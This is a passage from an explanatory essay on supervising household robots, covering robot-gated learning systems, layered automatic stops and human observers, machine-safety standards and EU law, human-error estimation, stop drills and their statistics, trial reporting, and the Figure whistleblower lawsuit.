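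*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is an early example of a robot-gated system. It trains several versions of a policy and treats a scene as unfamiliar when their proposed movements differ. A second model estimates the risk that the task will fail. When the unfamiliarity or the risk is too high, the robot hands control to a person, within a limit on how much help it may request. The person's corrections then become training data.

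*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses a driving example to show that a policy's uncertainty does not always match a human's judgement about when to intervene. Its system instead learns to predict when a person would step in. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) first asks a simple question, such as which cup the person meant, and requests a takeover only if none of its available movements would do the job.

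*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of a task the robot has finished. The robot calls for help if this estimate suddenly falls or stalls for too long. With the best settings, balanced accuracy was at least 96% on four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot called for help and the share of successful runs in which it did not. But the estimate may fall only after, for example, a mug has slipped from the gripper, so the method is more useful for teaching a robot than for preventing accidents.

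All these systems work only if the robot can wait safely until someone answers. Waiting is easy for a wheeled robot holding a towel, but not for one holding a pan over a lit burner, or for a humanoid that would fall over if it locked its joints. Policies may also need training in how to stop. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that several policies did not complete a prohibited task when run from the start, but did complete it when they took over partway through. Others responded unsafely, for instance by dropping a bottle, so the researchers trained policies to hold still instead.

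A remote operator may be busy with another household when the robot calls for help, so before allowing a chore, a household should consider what would happen if the robot had to wait ten minutes. If the robot fails to detect its own mistake, it won't call, and no operator will step in.

### How the layers combine

Suppose that an automatic stop misses 10% of dangerous movements and an observer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. In general,

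combined miss rate = automatic stop's miss rate × share of those misses that the observer also misses

If the automatic stop misses 10% of dangerous movements and the observer overlooks half of those, 5% get through. If the observer overlooks all of them, 10% get through and the observer adds nothing. For example, a camera and a person can both fail to see a dark cable on a dark floor, or a child behind a kitchen island.

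The safest combinations therefore use protections that fail for different reasons. The factory system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) slows or stops its robot when a learned model predicts a possible collision from 3D sensor data. If that model fails, the robot's separate collision detection can still stop it on contact. An observer helps most with errors that both detect poorly, such as the robot picking up the wrong bottle.

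Separate detectors still share a weak point if they all stop the robot through the same circuit. If that circuit fails 1% of the time, the combined miss rate in the first example rises from 2% to about 3%. False stops also add up. If the automatic stop and the observer each interrupt 5% of safe chores independently, together they interrupt almost 10%.

### When one layer weakens another

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes several protections built into a PR2 robot that puts food into a person's mouth. Its arms yielded when pushed, and the user could stop it by clicking anywhere on the screen. A run-stop cut power to the motors. A monitor compared signals from cameras, microphones and force sensors with those from normal feedings. If something unusual happened, such as a loud noise, the robot stopped and moved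 its arm back, keeping the spoon level.

For a study with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves, the researchers made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, since it was not the focus of the study and an experimenter was always ready to press a button. They also switched off a function that moved the arm away when its artificial skin sensed contact, because false readings could have disturbed the arm's movements. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 feedings, and the only failure occurred when a participant accidentally clicked stop.

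These were sensible choices for a supervised study, and the researchers reported them openly. But the study got its good result with a person partly replacing the monitor. A family using the same settings without an experimenter would have less protection than the study's participants.

Suppose the change raised the monitor's miss rate from 10% to 30%, and the experimenter missed 20% of dangers. Together they would miss 6% instead of 2%, and the monitor alone would miss 30%. The experimenter can also become complacent about a robot that usually stops itself. If the experimenter's miss rate rose to 50%, the two together would miss 15%, not much better than the 20% the experimenter originally missed alone. These rates are invented, but they show why a team should not become less careful with one safeguard because it trusts another.

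### Which should be the main protection

The case for relying mainly on automatic stops is that people are slow and lose concentration, and that having to watch a robot constantly takes away much of the benefit of owning one. Li and colleagues argue that constant watching also becomes impractical with many robots. Park and colleagues thought that a feeding robot should ideally be safe without close supervision, which would give its users more independence. Factories already rely mainly on automatic stops, with the emergency stop as a backup.

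The case for relying mainly on the observer is that automatic stops handle unfamiliar dangers poorly, and homes produce such dangers. The monitor that Mahato and Ren tested became much less accurate when they changed the disturbance, and HD-Guard missed almost half of the dangers or flagged them too late. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues note that reducing human intervention can save money, but withholding help when a robot needs it can make the robot less safe.

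Specifying how much time there is to stop the robot resolves much of this disagreement. A person is too slow to prevent pinched fingers or sudden swings, so the main protection against these has to be a limit on force, speed or distance. For now, the observer should be the main protection against errors that leave more time to react, such as a wrong medicine or a phone on its way to a hot cooktop. Failure detectors and vision-language models can help by prompting the observer to look, but they have not yet performed well enough to justify leaving the room. Certification should determine whether the limits on force, speed and distance are reliable enough.

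A household without an attentive adult should therefore give the robot only chores in which force and distance limits can handle the worst likely mistake, such as picking up soft toys in a room without stairs.

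## Testing the arrangement and deciding how far to rely on it

A household that relies on force, speed and distance limits for fast mistakes, and on an observer for slower ones, roughly follows the order of priorities in machine-safety standards. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, the designer first removes hazards through the design itself, for example by giving an arm motors too weak to break a finger. The designer then adds guards, automatic protective devices and complementary measures such as the emergency stop, and finally provides warnings and instructions. ISO is revising the standard, and the draft still puts design ahead of safeguards.

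### What the standards require

The standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). Like the industrial manual on robot stopping functions, it forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards. In an earlier edition, ISO (1996) called the stop a backup measure, for instance if something else fails.

The rule exists because a guard works whether or not anyone is paying attention, while an emergency stop does nothing until a person notices an existing danger.

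Two other requirements in ISO 13850 are hard to meet in a home. The stop must not create additional hazards, and a person deciding whether to press it must not have to consider what will happen next. A humanoid that may collapse when stopped fails both, because it could fall on a toddler. The observer then has to make up for this design fault by pausing to check where the toddler is before pressing.

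The standard for care robots, ISO 13482 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2014), lists the hazards of each type and requires makers to remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level. It allows for robots that touch people, and where appropriate it also covers harm to pets and property. Robots sold as medical devices are outside its scope, which may exclude some feeding arms. When ISO published it, there was no complete, internationally recognised set of limits for pain or injury in a collision, so makers could not simply look up how hard a robot may bump into a person.

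National standards bodies voted on a draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. The final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025 and was still in that stage in June 2026. It covers service robots in both homes and businesses.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) that safety depends on how people and robots affect each other, and that the revision has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the resulting hazards. The criticism is partly unfair, since ISO standards are voluntary and enforcement is up to governments. But the lack of test methods is a problem for supervision, because a robot that rarely fails makes its observer less attentive, and testing the robot alone cannot detect that.

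Lee also asks whose movements and abilities count as normal, and points out that older people have little say in the working groups. The reaction-time experiments have a similar gap because most of their participants were young men.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, and an older directive applies until then. Both treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

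The regulation also has a new section on supervising autonomous mobile machines. According to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely, and to stop it from a distance or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must also be able to see the area it works in, directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and must not operate autonomously while the supervisory function is off.

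These requirements are sensible for a home robot, but they cover only the equipment, so a company could meet all of them and still give one tired operator twenty robots to watch.

It is also unclear how many home robots the regulation will cover. The 2021 proposal, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, excluded household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. The final law keeps both exclusions. A maker might argue that a humanoid that does the laundry is a household appliance, but the argument would be weaker for a robot that also lifts people out of bed. Researchers testing a robot in someone's home would have trouble using the laboratory exclusion.

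Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to provide a stop button or similar control that lets a person bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Makers must also enable that person to stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. A robot that uses a learned model to detect people and stop could qualify, while one that uses learning only to fold towels might not.

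The 2024 text applies these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Neither date has arrived, so Article 14 does not yet bind anyone who sells a home robot. Even when it does, the Act's duties for users will not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a care agency would have to assign competent people to oversee its robots but a family would not.

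### Putting a number on the observer

Nuclear and chemical engineers have estimated human failure rates for decades, because their plants also depend on people to respond to rare events. Two well-known methods are THERP, which Swain and Guttmann published for nuclear plants in 1983, and HEART, which Williams developed a few years later.

In HEART, an analyst picks a base error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

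error probability = base rate × [(E₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here E is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and a is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies.

Pressing a stop button could count as a quick, well-practised task that needs little skill, with a base error rate of 0.02. An unfamiliar situation can multiply that rate by up to 17, and a shortage of time by up to 11. If an analyst sets a, the proportion of each effect that applies, at 0.1 for unfamiliarity and 0.2 for time, the estimated chance of error is 0.02 × 2.6 × 3, or about 16%. A second analyst who chooses 0.2 and 0.5 gets 0.02 × 4.2 × 6, or about 50%.

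Both analysts made reasonable choices, so the method can show that an observer is far from perfect, but not whether they miss one danger in six or one in two. HEART may also underestimate the effect of boredom. It multiplies the error rate by only 1.1 for the first half hour of inactivity. If an observer starts out catching 90% of dangers, a 15% fall in detection, like the one in the vigilance research, would raise their miss rate from 10% to about 24%.

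THERP includes a curve for the chance that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose a fault within a given time after an alarm. The standard estimates are 10% at ten minutes, 1% at 20 and 0.1% at 30. The curve assumes that the crew will not diagnose the fault in the first minute. Seeing an arm swing towards a lamp is much easier than diagnosing a reactor fault, so the curve does not transfer directly to a home. But it shows that the low error rates engineers sometimes quote for people depend on having many minutes to respond.

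Chemical plants commonly use a simpler rule and assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. That means assuming the operator fails at least one time in ten, even with a clear alarm, a practised response and usually ten minutes or more to act. Some guidance allows one failure in 100 under stricter conditions. A home observer often has no alarm and only two seconds to act, so claiming even a tenfold reduction needs evidence.

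Engineers rate automatic safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that rarely have to act, the limits are as follows.

| Protection | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| Operator responding to an alarm, usual credit | 1 in 10 at best |
| Automatic function, SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Automatic function, SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Automatic function, SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

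Safety functions that operate frequently have limits per hour instead. Many of those on factory robots must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a home robot makes a dangerous movement every ten hours and its observer misses one in ten. One dangerous movement then goes unstopped every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the factory limit.

However, this comparison makes automatic stops look better than they are, because the ratings measure only how often the sensors and circuits fail. A distance sensor that works perfectly will not stop a robot from putting bleach in soup. For dangers that the automatic stop cannot recognise, an observer who misses one in ten is much better than the automatic stop alone.

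### How to run a drill

A direct way to measure an observer's performance is to stage faults and count how many the observer misses. Staged faults can also keep observers alert, but a test needs more control than training does. This procedure is a suggestion and is not based on any standard.

1. Choose several kinds of fault, such as an arm that swings too wide, a base that creeps towards a taped line and a gripper that picks up the wrong bottle. Empty the bottle first.
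2. Mark the point that the robot must not pass in each fault. Set an automatic limit just beyond it, so that nothing bad happens if the observer misses.
3. Let a computer choose the times at random during ordinary chores. The person running the test should stay out of the observer's sight, because a glance at the robot could give the fault away.
4. Film the robot together with a small light that comes on when the observer presses the button.
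5. For each fault, record when it began, when the observer pressed, when the motors received the stop, when the robot stood still and how far it had travelled.
6. Count a stop before the marked point as a success, a stop after it as late, and no press as a miss. Also count every press during normal operation, and review the video to decide which were false stops.

When a fault is staged, the software can log exactly when the wrong movement began, which is hard to establish after a real accident. The camera still needs to be reasonably fast. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 1.7 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, and about 2 mm at 240. A gap of 1.7 cm matters a great deal when the arm is near someone's mouth, though hardly at all when it is near a sofa.

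The test should cover the conditions in which the observer will work. A father who supervises the robot after dinner should take the test after dinner, with the doorbell ringing once or twice. A remote operator should take it over the household's internet connection while someone is streaming a film.

If nine stops take 0.8 seconds and the tenth takes five, the average is only 1.2 seconds, so the results should also include every late stop and the slowest times. They should list late stops separately from misses, because a closer button may fix late stops but won't prevent misses. The calculations below count both as failures.

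### How many drills are enough

An observer who stops all 30 faults in a test has done well, but the result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 30 drills, p is 9.5%, so the observer could still fail to stop almost one dangerous movement in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. The table shows how many drills a team needs if it allows for a few failures.

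| Failures in the test | Drills needed to show a rate below 10% | Drills needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

A short test can also reject good observers. Someone who fails only 2% of the time has about a 45% chance of at least one failure in 30 drills. If the team lets such a person try again, it should count all the drills together, because repeated attempts also give worse observers more chances to pass. Someone who fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of a perfect score in one set of 30, but a 12% chance of at least one perfect score in three sets.

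At one drill every 20 minutes, 30 drills take ten hours and 300 take 100 hours. A team could finish 300 drills in one working day by staging one about every 90 seconds, but the observer would then expect a fault at any moment. Observers detect common events more reliably than rare ones, so even drills every 20 minutes probably overstate how well they detect real faults.

The formula also holds only if the drills are a fair sample of real dangers. Thirty drills with the same arm swing, all on one evening, are poor evidence of how the same person will react when the robot picks up the wrong medicine. A company also cannot test its best employee and apply the result to a caregiver. In practice, 30 varied drills are a reasonable minimum for each observer, and most households or small research teams could not support a claim of 99% reliability.

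The risk from a given observer failure rate depends on how often the robot does something dangerous. If the robot makes one dangerous movement in 50 hours and runs for two hours a day, an observer who fails 10% of the time fails to stop one about every eight months. At a 1% failure rate, that happens about once in seven years. Whether once every eight months is acceptable depends on how serious the usual result is, such as a broken mug or a broken wrist.

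### What a trial report should disclose

Drill results are of little use to a buyer if the company keeps them private. Ando, who works in the industry at Panasonic, proposes in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that every robotics paper include a short "deployment-evidence card". It would list the length of the evaluation, the number of trials, the number and type of human interventions, the slowest response times, the safety monitor and the conditions that the researchers excluded. Researchers could also write "not measured" for any item, which takes no extra work and keeps readers from assuming too much.

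For a trial in a home, a useful report would add the details of supervision:

- how many observers there were, where they stood, what training they had and what else they had to do
- how many hours the robot ran, how many of those someone watched, and the longest watch without a break
- how many stops people and automatic systems made, and how many turned out to be unnecessary
- near misses, meaning events that could have hurt someone but did not, including dangerous movements that nobody stopped
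- the results of any drills, with the number of drills as well as the failures
- anything the team changed for the trial, such as removing knives or switching off a sensor

The number of stops needs to be read alongside the hours of operation, because three stops in ten hours is 100 times the rate of three stops in 1,000 hours. Near misses are also worth recording, since injuries are too rare to measure in a short trial.

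Academic teams publish much of this, for example in the reports on the PR2's week in a home and on the feeding robot. Figure's account of its 30-home trial gives success counts for each chore but not the number of safety interventions.

Videos can't replace these numbers. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows a robot under ideal conditions, not in the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe.

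Companies have an understandable reason not to publish their stop counts, because a company that reports 40 stops looks worse than one that reports none, even though its observers may have been more careful. Publishing false stops and reviewed near misses alongside the total would reduce this problem, because readers could see whether the observers were cautious or the robot was dangerous. Requiring every company to report the same items would also reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly.

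Companies should be equally open about their observers' workload. In a lawsuit, a fired Tesla manager has accused the company of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). If companies published how many hours each operator works and how many vehicles each oversees, outsiders could check such claims without waiting for a court.

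### The lawsuit against Figure

The emergency stop is one issue in a lawsuit against Figure. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him that September for warning executives about dangers from its humanoids.

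Gruendel alleges that he tried to get an emergency stop added to the robot system at Figure's workplace to protect employees who had to be near the robots. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his claim that the company seemed to cooperate and then more or less abandoned the effort. The summary in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds allegations that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls.

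He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash 6 mm deep in the refrigerator's steel door. He says Figure had no system for tracking such near misses. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that in his written warnings he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". News outlets have reported no ruling or settlement, so the allegations can't be treated as established.

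Even if all of them are true, they mostly concern the Figure 02, an older model, and the company's own workplace before September 2025. They do not show how Figure supervised its robots in the rented homes a year later. But the refrigerator punch would have been too fast for any observer to stop, so a limit on the arm's speed or a rule about distance might have helped the employee more than a certified button.

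The dispute also shows why near-miss records matter. If a company kept a dated log and let an outside reviewer see it, it could answer this kind of accusation with evidence. Without a log, it could not publish its number of near misses.

### When the observer can leave the room

For home robots to be useful, constant supervision must eventually end. When to end it should be decided separately for each chore, since a robot that can safely pick up socks may still be dangerous with a kettle. There are several possible criteria for this decision, and each has weaknesses.

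One criterion is a long record without dangerous movements. This measures what the household cares about, and a company can collect it during normal use. But showing with 95% confidence that a robot makes fewer than one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a single one. At two hours a day, that is about four years in one home or 15 days in 100 homes. Pooling homes makes the criterion practical, but a good average can hide a home with unusual hazards, such as a steep staircase. Someone also has to review the recordings, because an inattentive observer can miss dangerous movements and report a clean record.

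A company could instead count how often the observer prevented harm that the automatic stops would have let through. This tests the observer's contribution directly, but the count is meaningful only if the same observer does well in drills. Otherwise, a count that stays at zero for months could mean either that an alert observer would add nothing or that the observer was asleep.

Drills also help to show how much protection a household would lose by withdrawing its observer. If the observer misses 10% of dangerous movements, ten times as many would go unstopped without them. If the observer misses 60%, only about 1.7 times as many would. This smaller loss is a reason to find a better observer or a safer chore before deciding that the robot can work alone.

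Under a stricter criterion, a robot may work unsupervised only if its worst likely mistake would be tolerable with nobody there. This doesn't depend on how often the robot fails, so it can be applied even to a new robot without a record. The objection is that nobody can list all of a learned policy's mistakes in advance. Physical limits partly answer this, because a weak arm in a closed room cannot do much harm however it moves. The criterion also excludes many of the chores people most want done. Some families will reasonably accept more risk than others, provided that the risk falls on adults who have agreed to it.

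Moving the observer to another building requires a separate test, in which the remote observer should do as well in drills as the person in the room did. The move would reduce costs and leave the family's evenings free. The main argument against it is that a remote observer cannot pull a trapped hand out of a gripper, pick up a fallen robot or put out a fire. Until the robot's limits make such accidents very unlikely, someone who can do these things should therefore stay in the home, though they could be reading in the next room.

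Ando gives a good reason not to combine these criteria into a single score, as companies will want to do. In his scheme, safety is a gate, so a robot that falls short on it is not ready, however well it performs its tasks. By the same logic, a 99% success rate at folding towels should not make up for failed drills. With gates, however, one badly chosen threshold can keep an observer in the room for years over a trivial risk, which is another reason to set thresholds separately for each chore.

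Ando warns that a software update can invalidate earlier safety evidence. A new policy that folds towels better may also swing the robot's arm differently. Restarting the tests from zero after every update would be safest, but a company that updates its robots monthly would never finish. A workable compromise is to keep the evidence for force and speed limits that the update cannot change, repeat a set of recorded test situations on the new policy, and have an observer watch the first sessions in each home.

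The observer should also come back when the household changes (for example, when a grandchild visits), when the robot starts a new chore, and after any dangerous movement. The family should agree on these conditions before the first unsupervised session and leave the stop button where everyone can reach it.
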